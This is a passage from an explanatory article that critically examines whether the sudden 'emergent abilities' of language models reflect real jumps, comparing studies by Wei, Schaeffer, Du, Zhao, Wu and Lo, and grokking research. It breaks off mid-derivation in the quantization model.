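Jason Wei, lead author on the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei accepts that performance on some tasks jumps under exact match but improves smoothly under another metric. He argues that the jumps still matter because exact match is often what people care about. He also argues that benchmarks should reward what users need, because researchers work to improve their benchmark scores.

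This is a good reason to keep reporting exact match, but it does not address the cause of the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues can agree that only the exact answer will do and still say that the models approached it gradually. They concede that the best metric depends on human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds. If those judgements do have thresholds, a jump in usefulness can be real even when the per-token error rate falls smoothly.

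Wei also argues that a smooth substitute metric is valuable only if it predicts the score that matters. He had seen no substantial evidence that such metrics predict exact match or multiple-choice scores. His own group could not use the steady improvement in LaMDA's loss to predict when its test scores would rise. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but he says other behaviour is unpredictable even from models trained with half the compute.

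This criticism of the 2023 experiments is fair, because they rescored existing models and forecast nothing. Hu and colleagues later answered it in part by forecasting a somewhat larger model's success rate on programming problems. The question is more open for multiple-choice tests, because the incorrect answers weaken the link between compute and score.

Wei's third objection is that smooth scores on some tasks do not imply smooth scores on all. His example is the kink in LaMDA's loss on transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet. Under a single power law with exponent α and floor L∞, the slope of the loss is

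$$\frac{dL}{d\ln N} = -\alpha\,(L - L_\infty)$$

so as the loss falls, the curve against the logarithm of model size can only get flatter. Averaging over questions with different exponents does not change this. If the loss begins to fall faster, no single power law describes it, and the metric cannot be the whole explanation.

One could reply that a kink between a few widely spaced models may be a steep but continuous bend, and that Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration. But such a bend would still be hard to predict from smaller models, and their first premise requires predictability as well as continuity. They allow for such cases in the published paper, where they discuss a rival theory in which the power law itself has breaks and say that the two explanations could both be true, each for different abilities.

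Wei's last objection about metrics is that some scores that give partial credit also jump. Wei and colleagues scored three text-writing tasks from BIG-bench with every metric the benchmark provides for them, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare a model's text with reference texts. The jump appeared under all of them. They excluded two other tasks, unscrambling words and copying text, because credit for partly matching words makes no sense there.

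Schaeffer and colleagues answer that giving partial credit does not make a metric linear. BLEU measures what share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the reference text, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 5% to 10%.

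How far this reply goes for BLEU can be estimated with a simple calculation. If a model gets each word right independently with probability p, it gets a run of n words right with probability pⁿ. Ignoring chance matches and penalties for short answers, BLEU over a large body of text is then about

$$(p \cdot p^2 \cdot p^3 \cdot p^4)^{1/4} = p^{2.5}$$

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9, this gives BLEU scores of 18%, 57% and 77%. BLEU is nonlinear, but only about as much as exact match on an answer of two or three tokens. It can stay near zero only while the model gets most words wrong. If BLEU jumps from near zero between two models, accuracy on single words has also risen a lot, and that rise is harder to attribute to the metric. The reply also leaves out BLEURT, which uses a trained model to rate how close two texts are.

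Wei adds two patterns that he thinks no change of metric would smooth out. In one, performance on some tasks gets worse through several model sizes and then rises sharply. Exact match cannot produce this dip if each token becomes more likely to be right as models grow, but multiple-choice accuracy can, as in the earlier example of a popular misconception.

The other pattern appears with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This makes small models perform worse and large models perform much better. But scores with and without chain-of-thought prompting can both rise smoothly as models grow, and the two curves can cross without a jump in either.

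### Three conclusions of different strength

People cite the *Mirage* paper for three claims: that metrics can create apparent jumps in ability, that they created the jumps reported in 2022, and that language models have no real jumps.

The mathematics and the vision experiments establish that metrics can create jumps, but each task has to be checked separately to see whether the metric created the reported jump. The evidence is good that the metric produced the long flat stretch in GPT-3's arithmetic scores, since small models turned out to succeed occasionally, but it is weaker for the steep rise that followed. The argument rests on two or three tasks for LaMDA and on the count of metrics for most of the other abilities on Wei's list. None of the experiments supports the claim that real jumps do not exist, because other tasks and models could still have jumps that do not depend on the metric.

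Schaeffer and colleagues say in both the preprint and the published paper that they are not making that last claim, but the two versions differ on how much of the reported jumps metric choice explains. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that "metric choice is likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at NeurIPS, they changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added a limitations section, which says that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages.

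The published version of "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" softens some claims but not others. A figure caption still describes emergent abilities as "created by the researcher's chosen metrics", and the text still says that three factors can "fully" explain sharp and unpredictable changes. Readers who look only at the figures will see a stronger claim than those who read the limitations.

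Schaeffer went further in May 2023, when he told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Stanford HAI's article also said that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, and quoted him as saying "we should be able to see it coming".

Even if every jump in the experiments came from the metric, the experiments don't show that new abilities can be predicted. To predict an ability, researchers must measure a quantity that improves steadily before the ability appears, and know what value of it corresponds to success. Schaeffer and colleagues found such a quantity for GPT-3's arithmetic, but only after the largest model existed. For an ability that no model yet has, researchers may not know which test to run.

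## Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Rescoring the same answers with a continuous metric can test whether the original metric caused a jump, but the result depends on which continuous metric the researcher picks. Expected exact match, p^L, is continuous in p, yet on long answers it stays near zero over most of the range of p. Stretching the vertical axis in the right places will straighten any curve that keeps rising.

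Convincing evidence that a jump does not come from the metric has to meet three conditions. First, the score should measure the ability in question. On a multiple-choice test, this rules out the log-likelihood of the correct option, which can rise along with that of the wrong ones. Second, small models should do no better than guessing on a test large enough to reveal a small gain, because rescaling the axis cannot turn a truly flat section of the curve into a slope. Third, researchers should train several models of each size, since one lucky run can look like a jump. So far, they have mostly met only one or two of these conditions at a time.

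### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues plotted performance against pretraining loss (the average loss on a model's training text) instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested snapshots saved about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28 models with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text.

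On twelve benchmarks, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of them, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, the school maths problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. None of the 28 further models did much better than guessing on these four.

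A small test set cannot explain the flat stretch on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. At chance accuracy (25%), the standard error is less than 0.4 percentage points. A model that answered 2% of the questions reliably and guessed on the rest would score 26.5%, about four standard errors above chance.

To check the effect of the metric, Du and colleagues rescored the snapshots on MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. Both scores became better than guessing once the loss fell below the same value as for accuracy. The Brier score also improved before that point, but it can do so without any gain in knowledge. If the four letters are correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each letter a quarter gets 0.75, even though neither has learned anything about the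 questions. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress.

They also compare the *Mirage* paper's LaMDA results with this baseline. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the rescored tasks. But that is weak evidence of a jump, because any smooth curve that starts worse than guessing and ends better has to cross the baseline.

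The continuous scores cover only two of the four benchmarks. On the maths problems, models write out a solution and get credit only for the exact final answer. The flat stretch there could occur because a correct answer requires many correct steps, as in the p^L formula.

### A bend is not a break

Du and colleagues propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With performance rescaled so that guessing scores 0, they write

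$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(\ell) & \text{if } \ell < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ℓ is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. Nothing in this definition requires f to start above zero. If it starts at zero, the curve has a bend at the threshold but no break, and this fits their own description of MMLU, where performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2.

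Suppose accuracy stays at 25% until the loss falls to 2.2, then rises by one percentage point for each further drop of 0.01. Suppose also that the loss falls with model size as a power law, with the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found. If a model has a loss of 2.2, one twice as large has a loss of 2.09 and scores 36%, and one ten times as large has a loss of 1.85 and scores 60%. A laboratory that made each model ten times larger than the last might record 25%, 25% and 60%, although the underlying curve is continuous.

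The bend is still a problem for the view that the metric explains everything. Before the threshold, none of the three MMLU scores shows a gain over guessing that a forecaster could extrapolate. The snapshots are too noisy to show whether the curve has a sharp corner or a tight bend, but a forecaster who has only the flat part could not extrapolate the rise from it in either case.

Prediction becomes easier, however, once any model has passed the threshold. All three model sizes follow the same curve, so developers could find it by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model for long enough, then estimate a 32-billion-parameter model's score from its expected loss. They could not simply reuse the threshold loss of 2.2 for another model family, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing models on a shared set of public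 text, with a correction for vocabulary size.

Learning the answer format could also produce a threshold. A model may complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" well before it can choose the letter for Canberra in a list of options. If the evaluator scores only the letters, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score will stay at chance level until the model can do this. Switching to a continuous metric therefore doesn't rule out this explanation.

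Like MMLU, RACE consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and Du and colleagues gave the models worked examples in a similar format, but RACE was one of the eight benchmarks that improved from the start. If they scored both tests in the same way, this is evidence against a general inability to use the format, which should have held back RACE too. They suggest that MMLU is harder because it tests knowledge up to professional level, while a RACE question comes with an article that contains the answer. The format may still account for part of the threshold on MMLU.

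### When training succeeds only sometimes

Most scaling curves show one trained model per size, so luck in training can create a jump or hide one. To measure this luck, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (revised February 2026). The networks differed only in their seed, the number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

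In one task, 200 networks of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40 digits. The networks received hints about each digit's position and wrote the answers backwards, which earlier research had found to help with longer sums. In the other task, 250 networks of each size learned to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers, and the test used 60.

At many network sizes, exact-match accuracy on 40-digit addition split into a low cluster and a high one. As the networks grew, the share scoring above 20% and the average accuracy of that group both mostly rose gradually. But the most common accuracy jumped from the low cluster to the high one.

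In this invented example, failed runs always score 2%, successful runs always score 95%, and only the chance of success changes with model size. The last two columns show results from laboratories that each train one model per size.

| Relative size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 21% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
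| 4 | 40% | 39% | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| 8 | 60% | 58% | 95% | 95% | 2% |
| 16 | 80% | 76% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 32 | 95% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The average rises by less than 20 points at each step. A single laboratory can only record 2% or 95%, and it has a 55% chance of seeing one clean jump between them. In most other cases, its score rises, falls back at least once and rises again. A laboratory would need more than 80 runs at each of the middle sizes to estimate the average there with a standard error of 5 points.

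In this example, no single-run curve can look gradual. In the real experiments, successful networks also improved with size, so a laboratory whose runs all happened to succeed would see steady progress. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found both abrupt and steady curves on the counting task by following one seed number across all the sizes. The same seed number gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is in effect a random selection of runs. The team chose the most extreme of 250 curves, so these examples show that both patterns can occur but not how often they do.

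### The largest token loss

Exact match could have produced the two clusters by itself. Suppose the networks' per-token losses were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1. On 40-token answers, expected exact match is e^(−40 × loss), so about 31% of the networks would score below 10% and about 35% would score above 90%. Only a third would score between 10% and 90%.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues therefore needed a continuous counterpart of exact match. They took the loss on each token of the correct answer, kept only the largest, and averaged this value over all test questions:

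$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ \max_i\ \ell_i(x)$$

Here X is the set of test questions, and ℓᵢ(x) is the loss on token i of the correct answer to question x, given the correct tokens before it. The largest of several continuous quantities is also continuous, so this score has no cut-off.

The maximum per-token loss suits exact match because a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a network gives one correct token of a 40-token answer a probability of 1% and every other correct token 99.9%. Its average loss is 0.12 per token, but its largest loss is 4.6. If the largest loss is below 0.69, every correct token has a probability above one half, so a network that always writes the most probable token will get the whole answer right.

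The addition networks still formed two clusters under this score, so exact match alone did not cause the clustering. The evidence is weaker on the counting task because the failed runs spread out into a wide, low peak.

Size can still have threshold effects. On the addition task, the high cluster first appeared abruptly, at three layers when the researchers varied depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. (Attention heads are the parts of the network that look up information elsewhere in the text.) On the counting task, one-layer networks never handled the longer sequences, however wide they were. Zhao, Qin and colleagues interpret these points as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum. Layers also come only in whole numbers, so the step from two to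 three cannot show whether the change is gradual on a finer scale.

Luck can also explain some cases in which larger models do worse. As the counting networks got wider, average accuracy fell before rising again, because the average mixed successful and failed runs. The networks that scored at least 50% kept improving throughout, and only the chance of success fell and recovered. Wei had cited such dips as a pattern that no change of metric would smooth out.

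### From toy tasks to language models

Zhao, Qin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters, because training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer to random values, then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

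With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, one cluster of runs scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, all runs scored around chance or better.

At 10%, the models' loss on MMLU also formed clusters. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results are from the closest distribution with a single peak, gave a p-value below 0.001. Loss on general text had a single smooth peak, so the clusters did not simply reflect some runs being worse at everything.

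The low cluster is better evidence about answer format than about knowledge. A model that guesses among four letters scores about 25%, so a model that scores near zero is not giving valid answers. The experiment shows that learning to answer in the required format can be all or nothing. This supports the idea that format contributes to thresholds on MMLU, although Du and colleagues' models already scored at the level of guessing before their threshold.

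All 80 runs also started from the same pretrained weights except in the layers that the researchers reset, so unlike models trained from scratch, they could not differ in what the lower layers had learned from the original training data. The comparison across model sizes covers only two models. With 10% MMLU data, Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently did at least as well as guessing. The main text gives 80 runs for this model, but an appendix gives 20 per mixture. Twenty runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

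Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided the problem of shared weights by comparing Pythia models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never succeeded at continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did.

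This extends the result to models trained on ordinary text, but each main test used a single prompt, and ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Baherwani and colleagues used a cut-off, counting a success when the correct token was the most probable one. They also found that its probability rose abruptly, but they measured this within individual training runs, not across sizes.

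Seeds may matter less for many other abilities. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, van der Wal and colleagues found in 2025 that abilities generally appear at similar stages of training in different runs, though some runs differ substantially. Du and colleagues' three large models also began to improve on MMLU at about the same loss. This suggests that luck did not play a large part, but three runs are too few to be sure.

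### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can stay flat while results on individual questions change a lot. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that models below the scale at which performance jumps improve on some questions while getting worse on others. They tested 56 models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Pythia on MMLU and five multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench.

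Their continuous metric keeps only the part of the Brier score that concerns the correct option and reverses its sign, so that higher is better:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(1 - q_{t,\text{correct}}\right)^2$$

K is the number of questions, and q is the correct option's probability after the probabilities of the offered options are rescaled to sum to 1. Wu and Lo saw no reason to prefer one way of dividing probability among the wrong options over another. A model that gives the correct option 0.40 scores −0.36 whether the wrong options get 0.20 each or one of them gets 0.45.

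Under this metric, the jump on a task called Persian-QA became a smooth improvement, but performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. Differences between model families could explain some of the remaining sharpness, since the 56 models did not share training data or architecture.

Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by difficulty, using the average score of all the models below the threshold. On hard questions, performance fell with scale and then rose. On easy questions, it rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

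One hard question is in which direction heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy. The smaller models gave this option an average probability of 0.18, which is below chance. They gave 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the word "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the simpler question without the negation and only later learn to account for the negation.

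Part of the cancellation is arithmetic, because if the average stays flat while scores on some questions fall, scores on others must rise. The sorting could also create opposite trends, because the researchers sorted the questions using the same models whose curves they then plotted. Suppose the smallest models assign every option a probability of 0.25, which scores −0.56. Slightly larger models differ only in sharing a bias toward certain answer letters, so they assign the correct option 0.40 on half the questions and 0.10 on the rest. Sorting by score labels the first half easy and the second half hard. The easy group then rises to −0.36 and the hard group falls to −0.81, although no model has learned any answers. If still larger models lose the bias, the easy group's score falls again.

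Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would help test this, as long as the two sets did not tend to make the same mistakes. The negation example suggests that real misunderstandings cause at least some of the decline on hard questions. The sharp rise beyond the threshold does not depend on the sorting, because it appears in the average over all questions.

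### Forecasting from the two groups

Wu and Lo used the opposite trends to forecast performance above the threshold with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich. They split the questions into easy, medium and hard groups, then fitted one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, using only the models below the threshold. They averaged the two curves to predict the continuous score of larger models, then converted that score to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the smaller models.

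On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise, but an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration.

These forecasts used information that a real forecaster would lack. Wu and Lo identified the threshold by looking at where accuracy rises sharply, which requires results from models above it. They also chose curves to suit the trends they had observed, a second-degree polynomial for hard questions and a fifth-degree one for easy questions. A parabola fitted to a U-shaped trend can only predict an ever faster rise, and it will eventually pass the highest possible score. Berti and colleagues likewise warn that the method uses retrospective data to set the difficulty levels and the threshold, which may limit its use on new tasks. Wu and Lo doubt that every emergent task has these opposite trends,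 and they leave tasks scored by exact match to future research.

### Sharpness without complete unpredictability

A laboratory whose models all score at the level of guessing on a test may want to know whether a model ten times larger will do better. If Du and colleagues are right, it needs to know the loss threshold for that test. Four benchmarks shared a threshold of about 2.2, which is encouraging, but the researchers discovered this only after models had crossed it, and they say that new thresholds may not appear at larger scales. Wu and Lo's results suggest looking for a second rise on the easy questions, but that rise begins at about the same scale as the jump, so it would give little warning.

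Whether a run succeeds can depend on luck. If a run at the larger size has a 60% chance of success, no one could predict whether a particular run will succeed, but the chance itself may still follow a smooth trend. Zhao, Qin and colleagues therefore recommend predicting both the likelihood of success and the performance of a successful run. A laboratory that can afford only one large run would have to estimate that likelihood from smaller models, and none of those below the minimum capacity would succeed.

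None of the three studies shows a true discontinuity in performance as model size increases, though a change can be sharp without being discontinuous. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that continuous metrics smooth out some reported jumps, but that other researchers have questioned how general this is. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* bases its conclusion about the metric partly on work by Du and colleagues and by Wu and Lo. That conclusion is not fully independent, because Tung-Yu Wu is a core contributor to the survey. The survey also leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

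## Sudden learning during training, and averages that hide it

Charts that compare separately trained models have gaps between model sizes, and random variation between training runs adds uncertainty. Researchers who follow a single network through training can save it as often as they like, test each saved version and examine its weights to check whether an apparent jump is made up of smaller steps.

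### Grokking

The best-known jump during training is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues reported in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96, as the hours on a clock do after 12. The network trained on half of the table and was tested on the other half. Accuracy on the training half came close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the test half was barely better than guessing until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

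Two explanations from earlier sections don't apply here. Each answer is a single token, so exact match does not multiply many probabilities. The test half also has more than 4,600 equations, enough to reveal a small gain. But the logarithmic axis does make the rise look more abrupt. On an ordinary axis, the flat stretch would take up the first tenth of the million steps, and the rise could take up much of the rest.

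The loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, and only then began to fall. By this continuous measure, the network was getting worse at unseen equations for most of the stretch in which accuracy stayed flat.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When Power and colleagues trained on around 25–30% of a table of permutations of five objects, each percentage point of data they removed raised the median time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting the training data from 30% to 25% of the table makes the median time five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, the training and test accuracy curves stay closer together.

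### A smooth loss counted within a tolerance

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reports a late rise in accuracy in a model simple enough to solve by hand. A "teacher" multiplies each of 1,000 input numbers by a fixed weight and adds the results. A "student" of the same form learns the weights from examples, and its loss is its average squared error.

The student outputs a number, so it is never exactly right. To get an accuracy, Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε, a rule they take from *Omnigrok* (2022), a study of grokking beyond algorithmic data. The errors follow a normal distribution whose variance is the loss L, so

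$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\left(|\text{error}| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}}\right)$$

where erf is the error function. When the loss equals the tolerance, errors within one standard deviation count as correct, and accuracy is 68%. When the loss is a quarter of the tolerance, errors within two standard deviations count, and accuracy is 95%.

Training loss falls ahead of test loss because the training examples vary more in some directions than in others. Let ν be the variance of the training inputs along one direction, η the learning rate and t the number of steps. Then

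$$L_{\text{train}} \approx \text{average of } \nu\, e^{-4\eta\nu t}, \qquad L_{\text{test}} \approx \text{average of } e^{-4\eta\nu t}$$

over all directions. The student corrects its weights slowly in directions where ν is small. Mistakes there hardly affect the training loss, because the training examples barely vary in those directions, but they count fully on test inputs, which vary equally in every direction.

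This table applies their formulas for the later part of training to a student with about 1,110 training examples, a learning rate of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.001.

| Steps | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 66% | 0.051 | 11% |
| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 95% | 0.022 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.00006 | 100% | 0.0086 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 100% | 0.0025 | 47% |
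| 23,000 | 0.000001 | 100% | 0.00025 | 95% |

Test accuracy reaches 95% more than 20,000 steps after training accuracy does, yet the test loss falls throughout and the student undergoes no sudden change. If the tolerance were 0.1 instead of 0.001, the same student would reach 95% accuracy on the training examples after about 130 steps and on the test examples after about 2,100. Levi and colleagues therefore call grokking in this setting an artifact of how accuracy is defined, and see no transition from "memorization" to "understanding".

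The metric does not create the delay by itself, however. The test loss really is far behind the training loss, and the tolerance converts that difference into a gap in time. The gap also depends on the data. Write λ for the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. If λ is below 1 and the tolerance is very small, the gap is approximately

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{\lambda}}\right)}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}$$

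At a learning rate of 0.01, this gives a few dozen steps when λ = 0.1 and tens of thousands when λ = 0.9, as in the table. The number of steps grows without limit as λ approaches 1. If λ is above 1, the student has too few examples to determine the weights, and without weight decay (a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights) its test loss never falls below 1 − 1/λ.

Accuracy in this model rises late but not very steeply, since the loss has to fall about 170-fold for accuracy to climb from 10% to 90%. Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their model is peculiar in that accuracy depends only on the loss. They have shown that a late rise in accuracy is not enough to establish a change in how a network works. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same delay in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that uses no neural network. But the linear model does not explain the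 modular-division result, where the test loss rose for a long time before it fell.

### Inside a network that learns modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a case in which the test loss itself drops late and suddenly. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon mastered the training pairs but did not generalise to the rest until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

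They then worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as a set of angles, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations. For each possible answer c to the sum a + b, it computes a score close to a weighted sum of

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

over five "key frequencies", k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer, a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, so all five cosines equal 1. With equal weights, their sum is 5. For an answer that is off by one, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and their sum is about −2.0.

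To check this account, Nanda and colleagues kept only the waves at the key frequencies in the network's scores, and the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the network that carry the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

They turned these interventions into two measures for tracking the network through training. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything but the key frequencies, so it measures how well the rotation method works without interference from the rest of the network. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Removing them raises the loss if the network relies on the rotation method, but has little effect on it if the network has memorised the training pairs.

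| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | flat | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Nanda and colleagues call the three periods memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The network builds the rotation method during the second period, well before it improves on unseen pairs. In the third, weight decay removes the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which interferes with the general method until that method is strong enough to compete.

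Test loss is continuous and also stays flat before dropping, so scoring answers as right or wrong does not explain grokking on this task. But test loss is a poor guide to the state of the network, because it measures the general method and the interference together. Restricted loss separates them and shows that the method had been developing for thousands of epochs. The restricted loss curve isn't perfectly smooth either, as it bends when grokking begins.

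More data can remove the delay without removing the suddenness. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after some epochs of training. The lag that Levi and colleagues derived cannot explain a sharp fall in the training loss.

Nobody could have used restricted loss to forecast this network's progress, because calculating it requires the finished network's key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the drop will come. The measure does not transfer easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied it to modular subtraction and found that the network also depended on frequencies outside the key set, so the restricted loss was much worse than the ordinary loss.

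The role of weight decay is also uncertain. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or another form of regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their modular-division example. The cleanup account can explain that example only if something else played a similar role, as noise from training on small batches of data may have done.

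### Several measures at once

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) lists explanations of grokking besides those proposed by Levi and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues, including numerical precision, oscillations during training and a first-order phase transition, such as freezing. In physics, several properties of a system change together at a phase transition, so some researchers look for simultaneous changes in several continuous measures as evidence that a jump is real.

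In grokking, continuous measures of a network's internal state often change at different times, some before the network generalises and some after. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of independent directions a network uses to represent its input symbols. On modular arithmetic, the rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the network had generalised. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, reduced the share of the fall completed by the time of grokking from 87% to 25%. Truong also cites a measure of how well a network's internal waves line up, which reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking.

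A measurement taken at the moment of grokking can also be misleading. Truong compared two networks with slightly different limits on the size of their weights. At that moment, their effective ranks were similar, at about 46 and 48. After long training, the first network, which had only partly generalised, still had an effective rank of about 42, while the second network's had fallen to about 12.

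*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports measures that do change together. The paper trains a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict the text of Shakespeare one character at a time, once for each of five seeds. At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 characters. Words that occur in the training text counted as correct, and all others counted as incorrect.

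Training and validation loss fell smoothly. But around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correct words began to climb from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Two statistics of how words are spread through the text also changed. Both are based on counts of correct and incorrect words in 21-word windows of the text. The index of dispersion is the variance of these counts divided by their mean. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the counts are from a Poisson distribution, which describes independent rare events. The paper argues that because several independent measures changed suddenly, the abruptness can't be an artifact of the metric.

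These measures are not independent, because they all come from the same generated text and the same division into correct and incorrect words. If 15 words in a 21-word window are correct, the other six are incorrect, so each count determines the other and the two have the same variance. If each word is correct with probability s, independently of the rest, the index of dispersion is 1 − s for correct words and s for incorrect ones.

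| Share of correct words | Dispersion, correct | Dispersion, incorrect | KL divergence, correct | KL divergence, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

Even if the words were scattered at random, a rising share of correct words would make the dispersion of correct words fall below 1, bring that of incorrect words towards 1, and reverse which of the two KL divergences is larger. The paper reports this pattern and interprets it as a reorganisation of the model's output, but four of its measures may all just reflect the share of correct words. The rising share does not explain every finding, such as a brief return of the correct words' dispersion towards 1 during the transition.

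The measures are also less continuous than they look. By default, the model generated the most probable character at each position, so its output can change suddenly while the loss barely moves. A word counts as correct only if all its characters are right, which makes this an exact-match metric applied to single words. The model could therefore learn gradually and still show a smooth loss and an abrupt change in the generated words. The five seeds are better evidence than the number of measures, because they suggest that the timing of the change is reproducible.

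### How abrupt parts add up to a smooth total

Conversely, a smooth loss curve can hide sudden learning. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. In their model, the network learns the most frequently used skills first. Because the frequencies follow a power law, the average loss does too, even though the network learns each skill suddenly.

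To see how this works, suppose that predicting each token in a text requires exactly one skill. Number the skills from the most to the least common, and let skill k be the one needed for a share

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)}$$

of the tokens, where ζ(1 + α) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. A token has a loss of b if the network lacks the necessary skill and a lower loss of a if it has it. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

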